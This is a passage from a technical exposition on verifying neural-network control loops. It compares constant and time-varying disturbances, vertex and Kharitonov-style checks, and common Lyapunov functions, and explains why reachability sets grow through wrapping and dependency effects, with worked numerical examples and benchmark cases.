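A counterexample found with a constant disturbance still holds when the disturbance may vary, but the reverse is not always true. If a steady wind can blow a drone into a wall, the drone is unsafe under either assumption, whereas a drone that only a reversing wind can blow into a wall may still be safe in a steady one. CORA uses this when it computes inner approximations, which are sets that contain only states the plant can reach. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Manual v2026* that for linear plants these computations use inputs that stay constant within each time step. One of the algorithms for nonlinear plants keeps the input constant for the whole run by default. Leaving out other input signals only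 makes the inner set smaller, so every state in it is still reachable.

### A disturbance that reverses in step with the loop

How far the sets differ depends on the loop. Take a velocity with a controller that overshoots, so that each step reverses the velocity and leaves 90 per cent of it:

x_{k+1} = −0.9x_k + d_k, with |d_k| ≤ 1.

If x starts at zero, a constant disturbance d = 1 produces 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.18 and so on, and x settles at 1/1.9, or about 0.53. A disturbance that alternates between 1 and −1 produces 1, −1.9, 2.71, −3.44 and so on, and |x| approaches 10.

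| Steps | Largest \|x\|, constant d | Largest \|x\|, free d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 8.78 |
| long run | 0.53 | 10.00 |

If a tool uses boxes, declaring d constant doesn't improve its result, which is still the one in the right-hand column. The same is true of the pendulum's uncertain mass.

The gap arises because x is a weighted sum of past disturbances, with weights 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 and so on, starting from the most recent. A constant d multiplies the sum of these weights, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel. A varying d can match the sign of every weight, so its largest effect depends on the sum of their absolute values. In the loop x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + d_k, all weights are positive, so a varying d can take x no further than a constant d, which already takes it towards 10.

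The same calculation works for the pendulum near the upright position, under continuous feedback and with an outside torque of at most 0.01. With the control torque T = −θ − 0.5v, a constant disturbance tilts the pendulum by at most 0.0135 radians, and one that varies freely over time tilts it by at most 0.0137. With a tenth of the damping, T = −θ − 0.05v, a constant disturbance tilts the pendulum to 0.024 radians before it settles at 0.013. A disturbance that reverses about every 1.3 seconds, in time with the swing, increases the tilt to 0.104 radians. A well-damped controller therefore makes the two assumptions nearly equivalent for additive disturbances, but an analyst has to check the damping before relying on this.

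### A parameter that destabilises the loop by changing

A bounded additive disturbance can push a stable linear loop further out, but it can't make the loop unstable. A varying parameter can. In the following loop, s lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly each state feeds the other (the plus sign marks the value at the next step):

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.9(1 − s)x₂
x₂⁺ = 0.9s x₁ + 0.5x₂

For a constant s, this loop's matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.9√(s(1 − s)). The largest possible eigenvalue is 0.95, at s = 0.5. Since every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, the state converges to zero for every constant s.

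Now let s alternate between 0 and 1. From the state (0, 1), a step with s = 0 leads to (0.9, 0.5), and a step with s = 1 then leads to (0.45, 1.06), which is already larger than the starting state. In the long run, each pair of steps multiplies the state by 1.26, so it is about ten times as large after twenty steps.

With s = 0, x₂ affects x₁ but x₁ does not affect x₂, so both eventually decay. Switching to s = 1 at the right moment transfers the growth in x₁ to x₂ before it decays. Similarly, a child can make a swing go higher by raising and lowering their body, even though the swing would lose height if they held any one position.

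Damping does not reveal the problem with a varying s. For constant s, the loop does not oscillate, because every entry of the matrix is positive or zero and both eigenvalues are real and positive. Domain randomization would not reveal the problem either if it drew s once per episode, because even a thousand simulated plants, each with its own constant s, would all settle.

The loop is stable for every constant s between 0 and 1, but no single Lyapunov function can prove this for all s, because it would also prove that the alternating loop is stable, which it is not. If s is constant, the analyst needs a Lyapunov function that depends on s to prove stability.

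### What "verified" means for the unicycle

In the 2026 competition, the choice between a constant and a free disturbance arises in the unicycle benchmark. Its equations are

x₁' = x₄ cos x₃
x₂' = x₄ sin x₃
x₃' = u₂
x₄' = u₁ + w,

where x₁ and x₂ give the car's position, x₃ its heading and x₄ its speed. The car starts about 10.5 units from the origin and has to be in a small region around it within ten seconds, or fifty control periods. Sasaki and colleagues require only that w stay between −0.0001 and 0.0001, which read literally allows any signal within the bounds.

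JuliaReach's published benchmark code keeps w constant "for simplicity" and does not pass it to the network. The tool splits the initial set into 21 boxes and proves that each ends in the target region for any constant w in the range.

Sasaki and colleagues do not say how CORA and CROWN-Reach model w, so the meaning of the two tools' results depends on a detail of the benchmark files.

| Tool | Time for "verified" | Model of w | What the result covers |
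|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 7.1 s | constant, value unknown | constant errors only |
| CORA | 8.0 s | not stated | every error signal if w is an uncertain input; constant errors only if w is an extra state |
| CROWN-Reach | 10.5 s | not stated | every error signal if w is a time-varying uncertainty; constant errors only if w is time-invariant |

CORA's interface makes the uncertain input the more natural choice. If w is the plant's third input, after the network's commands u₁ and u₂, CORA lets it vary freely under the input rule that Althoff and colleagues describe. The competition entry plausibly models w this way, but this is only a guess.

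The difference between a constant and a varying w is probably harmless in this case. Ignoring the controller's reaction, an error of 0.0001 can change the speed by at most 0.001 and the position by at most 0.005 over ten seconds, whether it is constant or not. The initial set is ten times as wide in both speed and position. But simulated runs reach the target only at the last moment, so the proof has little margin. It would be surprising if a varying w violated the requirement, but a proof for constant w does not rule it out.

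In the competition's aircraft benchmark, a similar simplification does change the answer. Every second, a set of networks advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can often choose among three accelerations. The requirement must hold for every sequence of choices over ten seconds, and there can be up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. Tools that cannot handle this efficiently may instead use a fixed rule, choosing either the middle acceleration every time or the one that takes the aircraft closer to the other aircraft. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the requirement under the middle rule and found a violation under the other rule. The violation uses only accelerations the pilot is allowed to choose, so the original requirement does not hold, even though both tools verified it under the middle rule.

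### Limited rates of change

Between a constant and a free unknown there is a whole range of cases, which a rate limit describes. Suppose the disturbance in the overshooting loop can change by at most r per step. If d stopped changing, x would settle at d/1.9. Each change in d moves this resting value by at most r/1.9, and the loop retains 90 per cent of its distance from the resting value at every step. In the long run, that distance can't exceed ten times r/1.9, so

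|x| ≤ 0.53 + 5.3r.

With r = 0.01, the bound is 0.58, barely above the bound for a constant unknown. With r = 0.1, it is 1.05, which is twice the bound for a constant unknown but still far below 10.

A rate limit can also restore stability. For the two-state loop, measure the size of the state by

V = s x₁² + (1 − s)x₂²,

using 0.1 or 0.9 in the weights if s is closer than that to 0 or 1. As long as s is constant, V falls by at least 9.75 per cent per step. When s changes, the weights change with it, which can raise V. If s changes by at most 0.05 per step, the rise never quite cancels the fall, so the state dies out for every such signal. The true limit may well be higher. Even the alternation between 0 and 1 becomes harmless if s keeps each value for two steps instead of one, since the state then shrinks by 7 per cent every four steps.

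The rate limit has to hold from each step to the next. A log that shows a quantity drifting by one per cent over an hour does not establish a low rate if the quantity also jitters by half a per cent between samples. In the overshooting loop, jitter synchronised with the overshoot causes the damage.

For such a quantity, splitting the unknown into a constant part and a small free remainder is often better. Suppose d = c + g, where c is constant with |c| ≤ 0.8 and g is free with |g| ≤ 0.2. In the long run, the constant contributes at most 0.42 to |x| and the remainder at most 2, for a total of about 2.4, compared with 10 when all of d is treated as free. The split requires evidence that the remainder is small, but no limit on how fast d changes.

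The incremental gain that Wang and colleagues bound for neural network loops can also account for the remainder, because it limits how far apart two disturbance histories can drive the same loop. Suppose the gain from the disturbance to the state is at most 1.2. If the disturbance differs from a constant by at most ε at each step, then after K steps the state is at most 1.2·ε·√K from where the constant disturbance would have taken it from the same starting state. After 100 steps this is 12ε, so a safety proof for constant disturbances with a larger margin would extend to these nearly constant ones. The bound grows with √K, so the method is less useful for long runs.

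### Payloads, batteries, tyres and gusts

The physical cause of an unknown usually suggests a class, but the same quantity can belong to different classes in different runs.

| Unknown | Usual class | When that class is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| payload mass | constant | the machine picks up or drops a load, or the load is a sloshing liquid |
| battery voltage | slowly varying | the motors suddenly draw more current |
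| tyre friction | slowly varying on a uniform road | the wheel reaches ice, water or a painted line |
| gusts | free | much of the wind is steady |

If a payload drops once, the mass is constant except for a single jump, and letting it vary freely throughout the analysis would give looser bounds than necessary. In the overshooting loop, a single jump of d from −1 to 1 after x has settled takes x to 1.47, while a disturbance that keeps reversing takes it to 10. If the time of the drop is unknown, the analyst can run the tool once for each control period. Each run lets the mass vary freely during the chosen period and holds it constant before and after, at any permitted value on each side. The benchmark pendulum requires twenty runs.

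A drone's battery voltage declines over minutes as the battery discharges, but it also drops at once when the motors draw a large current, because the battery has internal resistance. A model that assumes the measured voltage changes slowly is therefore unsound for a drone that accelerates hard. The analyst can instead model the resting voltage as slowly varying and the drop as the current times an unknown resistance that is nearly constant during a flight. The fast changes then follow from the motor commands, so the tool need not treat them as an arbitrary signal.

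For tyre friction, the answer depends on whether the proof has to cover changes of road surface. Wear and warming take minutes or longer, but at 20 metres per second a tyre with a 15-centimetre contact patch moves fully onto ice in less than a hundredth of a second. That is shorter than every control period stated for the benchmarks discussed here. No useful rate limit covers such a fast change, and a car may cross several patches of ice in a row, so a braking controller for winter roads needs a proof that lets friction vary freely.

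A drone that hovers for ten seconds in a wind of 8 metres per second, with gusts of 2 metres per second either way, faces a nearly constant force plus a smaller varying one. The model must let the gusts vary freely, but letting the whole wind do so loses the advantage of treating the two parts separately. Over an hour's flight the mean wind may also change direction, so the model must then let it vary within a limit on how fast it can change.

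## Is it enough to check the extreme parameter values?

Checking a drone with eight uncertain parameters would take a hundred million runs on a grid with ten cells per parameter. The same parameter ranges have only 2⁸ = 256 corners, the combinations in which every parameter takes its lowest or highest value. In general, p parameters have 2^p corners, which the control literature calls vertices. The plant is exactly known at a vertex, so the analyst can use even a tool that doesn't support uncertain parameters. Intuitively, the worst case should also be at a vertex, such as the heaviest load with the weakest motor.

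The extreme values are sometimes enough, depending on what the analyst checks at them. The proof for the pendulum with T = −θ − 0.5v needed only the extreme masses, because V' depends linearly on q = 4/m. But simulating a loop with a neural network only at the extreme values is usually not enough.

### Four polynomials for a whole family

The best-known positive result is Kharitonov's theorem of 1978. It concerns differential equations of the form

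aₙy⁽ⁿ⁾ + … + a₂y'' + a₁y' + a₀y = 0

with constant coefficients. Such an equation is stable, meaning that every solution dies out, if all roots of the polynomial aₙzⁿ + … + a₁z + a₀ have negative real parts. Now suppose that each coefficient lies in its own interval, independently of the others. According to Kharitonov's theorem, all these equations are stable if and only if four particular ones are. The first of the four takes its coefficients, from a₀ upwards, in the pattern low, low, high, high, and then repeats. The other three start at a different point in the same cycle.

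*Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop* (Stefan, Welters and Elsinger, 2025) gives a fourth-order example with a₀ between 10 and 21, a₁ between 46 and 50, a₂ between 38 and 40, a₃ between 6 and 12, and a₄ between 0 and 1. The box of coefficients has 32 corners, but only four need checking. The roots of the polynomials at those four corners all have negative real parts, the closest to zero being −0.25, so the whole family is stable.

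Four polynomials are enough for a geometric reason. If some member of the family were unstable, a root would have to cross the imaginary axis as the coefficients changed from those of a stable member, so the polynomial would be zero at some z = iω. The even coefficients determine the real part of the polynomial at iω, and the odd ones determine the imaginary part. The values of the whole family there therefore fill a rectangle, with the four special polynomials at its corners. As ω grows, the value of a stable polynomial turns anticlockwise around zero. For zero to enter the rectangle through a horizontal side, one end of that side would have to be moving up and the other down, which is impossible because the side stays horizontal. The same argument excludes the vertical sides. Stefan and colleagues turn this into an algebraic proof that also covers a leading coefficient whose range includes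 zero.

Kharitonov's theorem has limited use for closed loops because it requires the coefficients to be independent. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kharitonov polynomial theory* lists this as one of the theorem's main limitations. Near the upright position, the pendulum with T = −θ − 0.5v has the polynomial z² + 0.5qz + (q − 2), and a lighter ball raises both coefficients together. Treating them as independent is safe but includes pendulums that cannot exist. If the coefficients depend linearly on the parameters, the edge theorem is more precise. It requires checking every edge of the parameter box, along which one parameter varies and the others stay at their extremes. A box with eight parameters has up to 1,024 edges. With a single parameter, the only edge is the whole range, so the edge theorem does not reduce what must be checked.

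Discrete time is less favourable still, and controllers on digital computers work in discrete time. Zaitsev (2023), in *On the asymptotic stability of linear difference equations with time-varying coefficients*, recalls that stability at all corners guarantees stability in between only up to third order, with the leading coefficient fixed at 1. From fourth order on, the analyst has to check the edges. Both tests also presuppose constant coefficients. In Zaitsev's counterexample,

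x_{t+2} + p·x_{t+1} + 0.5x_t = 0,

the state dies out for every constant p between −√2 and √2, but can grow almost threefold every two steps if p alternates between the two ends.

### Stable corners and an unstable middle

State equations contain matrices rather than polynomials, and for matrices a check of the corners can fail with only two states and one constant parameter. Let s lie between 0 and 1 in

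x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2(1 − s)x₂
x₂⁺ = 2s x₁ + 0.5x₂.

This is the two-state loop from the previous section with 2 in place of 0.9. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 2√(s(1 − s)). Both equal 0.5 at s = 0 and s = 1, so the state decays quickly. At s = 0.5 the larger eigenvalue is 1.5, and a state such as (1, 1) grows by 50% at every step.

The loop is unstable for every s between 0.067 and 0.933, which is 87 per cent of the range. A few random draws of s would almost certainly reveal the instability that checking only the two corners misses. Every matrix entry is linear in s, but the eigenvalues depend on the product of the two off-diagonal entries, which is zero at both corners.

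### One Lyapunov function for all corners

Checking the corners is enough if the same Lyapunov function works at all of them. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = Ax with polytopic uncertainty, meaning that A may be any weighted average of known vertex matrices A₁, …, A_N. The analyst looks for one positive definite matrix P such that V = xᵀPx decreases under all N vertex matrices. Such a V is called a common quadratic Lyapunov function.

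From a given state x, the vertex plants lead to N possible next states, all inside an ellipsoid where V is smaller than at x. Any other plant in the family leads to a weighted average of those N states. An ellipsoid is convex, so the average lies inside it too, and V decreases for the whole family. The argument applies to one step at a time, so the weights can change from step to step.

*Improving Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Robustness to Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses this test for cars that follow one another automatically. It also uses an extended version that limits how strongly a disturbance affects a chosen output, again checking only the vertices. *A Robust Control Architecture for Multirate Systems and their Interconnections* (2026) applies the principle to controllers whose parts run at different sampling rates, and notes that the matrix inequalities hold throughout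 the polytope if and only if they hold at its vertices. For a single V, checking the vertices therefore gives the same result as checking the whole polytope.

However, requiring a single V for all parameter values can be quite conservative. The search for P correctly fails for the loop with the factor 2, because no V can decrease along the unstable loop at s = 0.5. But it also fails for the loop with the factor 0.9, which is stable for every constant s. Requiring a common Lyapunov function can therefore lead us to reject a stable family, but this is not dangerous, unlike accepting an unstable family because we checked eigenvalues only at the corners.

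### Adding a network controller

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, extend the common Lyapunov function to linear plants with a neural network controller,

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B·N(x_t),

where each entry of A and B lies in a known interval. They assume N(0) = 0, so that all the plants share a resting point. Like Yin and colleagues, they replace the activation functions with quadratic constraints and search for P together with a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron. Those constraints involve only the network, so they are the same for every plant.

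A and B enter through V(x_{t+1}), which contains products such as AᵀPA. Zhang and Xu remove these products by rewriting the condition as an inequality for a larger matrix, a standard step called the Schur complement. For a single state with x⁺ = ax and V = px², the condition a²p − p < 0 is equivalent to the requirement that the matrix with rows (−p, ap) and (ap, −p) is negative definite. The parameter a no longer appears squared. The proof then goes as follows:

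1. Every plant in the family is a weighted average of vertex plants.
2. The larger matrix is linear in A and B, so the matrix for any plant is a weighted average of the matrices for the vertex plants.
3. A weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite.

One P and one list of weights that pass at all the vertices therefore pass everywhere. With the same limit on its size as in Yin and colleagues' method, the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 then lies in the region of attraction of every plant in the family. A different P at each vertex would prove only that the vertices themselves are stable. (The linear form makes the proof short, but it isn't essential. The original condition is convex in A and B, so checking that at the vertices would have been enough as well.)

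The number of vertices is the main obstacle. With n states and m commands, A and B together have n(n + m) entries, and if all are uncertain, there are 2^(n(n + m)) vertices. For a plant with twelve states and four commands, that is 2^192, a 58-digit number. Zhang and Xu mention published methods that reduce the count, but it still grows exponentially.

They therefore propose three relaxed conditions that need no list of vertices. The relaxations rest on an elementary inequality. If an uncertain entry f is at most r in size, then

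2fab ≤ γr²a² + b²/γ

for all numbers a and b and any γ > 0. The right-hand side no longer contains f, so one inequality covers the entry's whole interval, and the solver chooses γ to make the bound as tight as possible. Zhang and Xu prove that the three conditions succeed in exactly the same cases. For plants with more than one state, the second has the fewest unknowns and the smallest matrices, so it is usually the one to use.

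The larger test is a mass-spring-damper system, a row of carts with known masses and with spring and damping constants known to within 5 per cent. The controller is a network with two hidden layers, trained to imitate a conventional predictive controller. The table compares the vertex condition with the fastest relaxation and lists the volumes of the certified ellipsoids.

| Carts | Time, vertices | Time, relaxed | Volume, vertices | Volume, relaxed |
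|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | over 3 hours | 0.320 s | no result | 22,473 |

With three carts, the relaxation is about 4,000 times faster and loses less than one per cent of the volume. The other test is a pendulum, linearised about the upright position, whose length is between 49 and 51 cm. The vertex condition took 3.0 seconds and certified an area of 1.561, while the fastest relaxation took 0.5 seconds and certified 1.560. These ranges are narrow, so the results don't show how much the relaxations lose when a parameter is uncertain by 30 or 50 per cent.

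Much of the vertex count comes from treating matrix entries, rather than physical constants, as the unknowns. The stiffness of a spring between two carts appears in several entries of A. Three carts have three uncertain springs and three uncertain dampers, which gives 2⁶ = 64 vertices. If each cart interacts only with its neighbours and the discretisation follows Euler's rule, these six constants affect 14 matrix entries, and giving each entry its own interval produces 2¹⁴ = 16,384 vertices. With four carts, there are 256 vertices if the constants are the unknowns and about a million if the entries are. Under these assumptions the entries are linear in the constants, so the same theorem would apply to the smaller set of vertices.

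### Runs that peak between the corners

A certificate is one thing to check at the corners, and a simulated run is another. An analyst might simulate the loop at every corner and conclude that all other runs lie between these. A network with two neurons is enough to refute this:

x⁺ = N(x) + d, with N(x) = 2 − 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, −x) = 2 − 2|x|.

Let x start at 1 and let d lie between −1 and 1. The first step gives x = d, because N(1) = 0. If d is constant, the second step gives

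x = 2 − 2|d| + d.

When d = −1, x is −1, and when d = 1, x is 1. Both extreme values therefore satisfy a requirement that x stay below 1.5, but d = 0 gives x = 2. The requirement fails for every constant d between −0.17 and 0.5, which is a third of the range.

| Values of d covered | Possible x after two steps |
|---|---|
| the two corners | −1 and 1 only |
| every constant d | −1 to 2 |
| every d that may vary | −1 to 3 |

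The value 3 arises when d is 0 in the first step and 1 in the second. Letting d switch between its extremes doesn't produce 3, because all four sequences of −1 and 1 again end at −1 or 1. In the overshooting linear loop of the previous section, the worst disturbance did switch between its extremes, because the state was a weighted sum of the disturbances.

Adding the middle value to the test reveals the violation at the second step, but not every later peak. After three steps, d = −1, 0 and 1 lead to −1, −2 and 1, while the highest state that a constant d can produce is 1.33, at d = −2/3. Each further pass through the network folds the curve of x against d again. A finer grid can support a proof only if there is an upper bound on how much x changes between grid points. In this loop that bound roughly doubles with every step, so after twenty steps it is about a million times as large.

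The network in this example does not stabilise the plant, and a well-trained controller would normally bend the curve less. But the same difficulty arises without a network. With the linear controller u = −x, the plant x⁺ = x + pu reaches the state (1 − p)²x₀ after two steps. If p lies between 0.5 and 1.5, both extreme values give x₀/4, while p = 1 gives 0. Feedback multiplies the parameter by a state that already depends on it, so even a linear loop produces powers of p.

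### When two runs are enough

Corner runs enclose all the others if the loop is monotone, meaning that a higher state or parameter value always leads to a higher next state. Take v⁺ = v + N(v) + ω, where the network's slope stays between −1 and 0. The controller then pushes the velocity back without overshooting, so the run with the highest starting velocity and the highest ω stays above every other run, and the one with the lowest values stays below. These two simulations give the exact limits at every step, even if ω varies. If the slope falls below −1, a higher velocity can lead to a lower next velocity, and the argument fails. Bounds on the network's slope can show which case applies, but they must hold over all the states that the loop can reach.

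For some systems, checking a single corner is enough. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, study positive systems, whose states stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative. If each matrix entry varies within its own interval and the matrix of lower limits still gives a positive system, the whole family is stable exactly when the matrix of upper limits is stable. In the two-state counterexample, increasing s raises one off-diagonal entry and lowers the other, so neither corner is the matrix of upper limits. With both entries at their upper limit of 2, the larger eigenvalue is 2.5, so the family correctly fails the test.

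Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues add a network controller by bounding it between −Γ and Γ, where Γ is a matrix computed from the absolute values of the weights. This gives an explicit formula for how large a plant error the loop can tolerate, and the formula takes very little computation. But the test assumes that the network may act in the harmful direction at full strength, so it can succeed only if the plant is stable without any controller. They report a tolerable error of 2.04 for their network example. With the matrices as printed, however, the upper matrix is unstable even with no plant error, so either the matrices or the result must be wrong.

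### Products, quotients and powers

The corners are guaranteed to include the maximum if the checked quantity is convex or monotone in each parameter separately, because moving each parameter in turn to one of the ends of its range then never has to lower the quantity. They are guaranteed to include the minimum if the quantity is concave or monotone in each parameter separately. In the network example, 2 − 2|d| + d is concave, so the corners had to give the correct minimum, −1, but could miss the maximum.

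This condition permits products of different parameters. In the pendulum with uncertain mass and friction, the matrix entries contain q and cq. They are linear in each of q and c when the other is fixed, so the four corners are enough for a certificate like that of Zhang and Xu. A parameter may also appear in a quotient if it appears only in that one form. The mass enters the pendulum's equation only as 1/m, so the ends of its range give the ends of the range of q.

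The length L appears as 1/L in the gravity term and as 1/(mL²) in front of the torque. Suppose L lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other benchmark values stay fixed.

| Plant | Gravity factor 1/L | Torque factor 1/(mL²) |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.4 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| L = 0.5 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| L = 0.6 | 1.67 | 5.56 |
| average of the end plants with gravity factor 2 | 2.00 | 8.33 |

In the real pendulum with L = 0.5, the motor has 4 per cent less effect than in the weighted average of the two end plants with the same gravity factor. A certificate checked only at the shortest and longest pendulums therefore does not cover those in between. Separate intervals for the gravity and torque factors, as in Zhang and Xu's pendulum, do cover them, but also include an impossible pendulum that falls like a short one and responds to its motor like a long one. A triangle is tighter, with vertices at the two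 end plants and at a third plant with a gravity factor of 2.08 and a torque factor of 8.33. The third plant matches no real length, but the triangle contains the whole curve of real pendulums.

For more complicated formulas, engineers use a linear fractional representation, which replaces a quotient with a small feedback loop. Write the pendulum's mass as 0.5 + δ, where δ is at most 0.05 in size, and let a be the acceleration due to the torque. Then (0.5 + δ)a = 4T, which is the same as

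a = 8T − 2w, with w = δa.

The division has disappeared, and δ enters through a single multiplication. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) cites the general result that any plant whose equations are rational functions of the parameters (quotients of polynomials) has such a form. The form must be well posed, which for the pendulum means that the mass is never zero. A parameter that appears squared, such as L, needs more than one copy of its δ.

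The certificate then uses a quadratic constraint, here |w| ≤ 0.05|a|, which holds for every δ in the interval, not only at the endpoints. Junnarkar and colleagues treat the 25 per cent input error in their pendulum experiment the same way.

Simulating the corners can still find failures. Each corner is a permitted plant, so a run there that breaks the requirement is a genuine counterexample. The drone's 256 corners take little time to simulate, so this can be done before attempting a proof.

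## How fast do the computed sets become too large to use?

A tool can prove safety only for as many control periods as it can compute before its sets spread over most of the state space. Let r_k be the radius (half the width) of the computed set after k steps. Suppose that one step multiplies the radius by L, that the disturbance adds w, and that the tool's own approximations add e:

r_{k+1} = L·r_k + w + e.

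After two steps the radius is L²r₀ + L(w + e) + (w + e). Every later step multiplies all the earlier contributions by L again, which gives a geometric series:

r_k = L^k r₀ + (w + e)(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the fraction is k. The table shows the radius after 50 steps for an initial radius of 0.01, a disturbance of 0.01 and a perfect tool (e = 0).

| L | Part from the initial set | Part from the disturbance | Radius after 50 steps |
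|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 11.6 | 13 |

For L = 0.9 the radius never exceeds w/(1 − L) = 0.1. For L = 1.1 it doubles about every seven steps, so halving both the initial set and the disturbance keeps the set usable for only seven more steps. In all three rows the disturbance soon contributes more to the radius than the initial set does, because it is added again at every step.

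The growth that remains with e = 0 and the true value of L is real, and no better tool can remove it. The rest comes from the method, either through e or because the tool effectively uses too large an L. Simulation helps to separate real growth from growth the method adds, since the computed set can never be smaller than the spread of the simulated runs. Another test is to cut the initial set in half, run the tool on both halves and join the results. The true reachable set stays the same, so if the joined set is smaller than the original computed set, the method caused at least that difference.

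### Boxes around turning sets

The wrapping effect is the growth that comes from enclosing a set in a simpler shape at every step. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size, the smallest upright box around it after the first step is √2 times as wide as the square. At the next step, a reachability tool that uses such boxes turns this box rather than the original square and encloses it again, so after ten steps its box is 32 times as wide as the square.

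A turn by an angle θ widens the box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Shorter time steps reduce most other numerical errors but make wrapping worse. A full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees widens the box 16 times. As the steps shrink, the factor for a full turn approaches e^{2π}, or about 535. The embedding system of the first view reaches this limit because it moves the faces of its box continuously.

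*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) studies this rotation with a square of side 0.1. Its method covers the set with many boxes to a fixed accuracy instead of letting one box grow. The number of boxes rises with time, although the true square stays the same size.

The state of a stable loop can also rotate as it settles, which can make the computed box grow. Near the upright position, the pendulum with T = −θ − 0.5v under continuous feedback satisfies v' = −6θ − 4v, and its distance from rest shrinks by about 86 per cent per second. But even if the tool knows the controller's formula exactly, the tightest box around the runs with sides parallel to the θ and v axes grows about 3.2-fold per second in the long run. If the tool instead draws its box in the coordinates θ and (v + 2θ)/√2, the box shrinks by 44 per cent per second. With a tenth of the damping, T = −θ − 0.05v, the same kind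 of change hardly helps, because the state rotates much faster than it decays. The box then grows more than ninefold per second in either set of coordinates.

Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, follows a loop with a disturbance over 500 steps. It is a linear filter without a neural network,

x_n = 1.8x_{n−1} − 0.9x_{n−2} + 0.047(u_n + u_{n−1} + u_{n−2}),

whose input u varies between 9.95 and 10.05. In simulation x settles near 14. Interval arithmetic gives a range 117 wide after 10 steps, 320,000 wide after 20 and 6.7 · 10¹⁵ wide after 50. The true range at step 50 is only about 0.5 wide, even if the input varies freely.

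The intervals widen because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. The widths therefore follow the filter's equation with +0.9 in place of −0.9. In the long run, the original matrix multiplies the size of the state by 0.95 per step, whereas the matrix of absolute values, which governs the widths, multiplies them by 2.2.

Revol compares several remedies. One uses a fixed set of rotated coordinates, which takes little computation because the tool computes them only once. Lohner's method chooses new coordinates at every step so that the box turns with the set. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of state variables, but the error bound is much better. The bound for fixed coordinates is multiplied at every step by a factor that measures how skewed the matrix's eigenvectors are. In Lohner's method, this factor multiplies the effect of the starting set only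 once, and the remaining growth in the bound depends on the original matrix.

For linear plants, a set shape that can rotate avoids the problem. A zonotope with one generator for each step's disturbance reproduces the filter's true range exactly, apart from rounding, until the tool has to shorten the list of generators. For nonlinear plants, *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) credits Taylor models with avoiding wrapping to very high order, which lets them carry large initial sets over long times. This advantage applies to the starting state because the model's polynomial is a function of it. A freely varying disturbance is not part of that state, so unless the tool gives it a new variable at every step, its effect goes into the model's interval part, which can wrap like any other box.

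### When the tool separates the command from the state

*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) lists the dependency problem, along with wrapping, as possibly the most severe difficulty in such computations. In a control loop, the problem usually arises when a tool ignores how the command depends on the state. For the plant x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x, every step halves the state. If the tool first bounds u on its own, a state between −r and r gives a command between −0.5r and 0.5r, and the computed bounds on their sum are −1.5r and 1.5r. After ten steps, the true set is about a thousandth of its original width, while the computed set is 58 times that width. This error made the separate network bounds useless in Everett and colleagues' double integrator test.

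A theorem by Jafarpour and colleagues helps to separate lost dependence, which can be avoided while still using boxes, from wrapping, which cannot. If a function has the Lipschitz bound L, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the smallest box around its outputs is at most L times as wide as the box of inputs. For x⁺ = x + u with the controller substituted, L is 0.5, so a tool that uses boxes can still prove that the set shrinks. For the rotation by 45 degrees, L is √2, and no tool that encloses the set in an upright box at every step can achieve a smaller growth factor.

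Dependence can also be lost within the plant equations, as in p·x − p·x, and rearranging the equations can help. In an example from Jafarpour and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range, 0 to 4, for (x₁ + x₂)², but gives −2 to 4 for the equivalent x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂².

### Why the sets blow up suddenly

In the formula for r_k, the tool's error e is constant, but in practice it grows with the size of the set. Most tools replace curved functions with straight lines, and the error of a straight line grows with the square of the distance it covers. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) bounds this error over a box of states and commands and combines it with the outside disturbance in a single set. Conservative linearization, described under the second view, also treats the error as a disturbance.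 A larger set then causes a larger error, which enlarges the set again.

A simple model shows the consequence. Let

r_{k+1} = L·r_k + w + q·r_k²,

where q is half the size of the plant's second derivative. The radius stops growing only where q·r² − (1 − L)r + w = 0. This quadratic equation has a real solution only if

w ≤ (1 − L)²/(4q).

For L = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.005. The model is only an illustration with one state variable and fixed L and q, and no published tool follows it exactly. The table starts from a radius of 0.01.

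| Step | w = 0.004 | w = 0.006 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.19 | too large to use |
| 120 | 0.055 | 1.1 | too large to use |
| 125 | 0.055 | 360 | too large to use |

With w = 0.01, the radius takes 40 steps to reach 0.38 and only ten more to reach 30. For the same L and w, the formula without the quadratic term gives a radius of 0.1. With w = 0.006, the method fails before step 125, but an analyst who had verified the first 50 steps would have seen nothing unusual and would have little reason to expect the failure.

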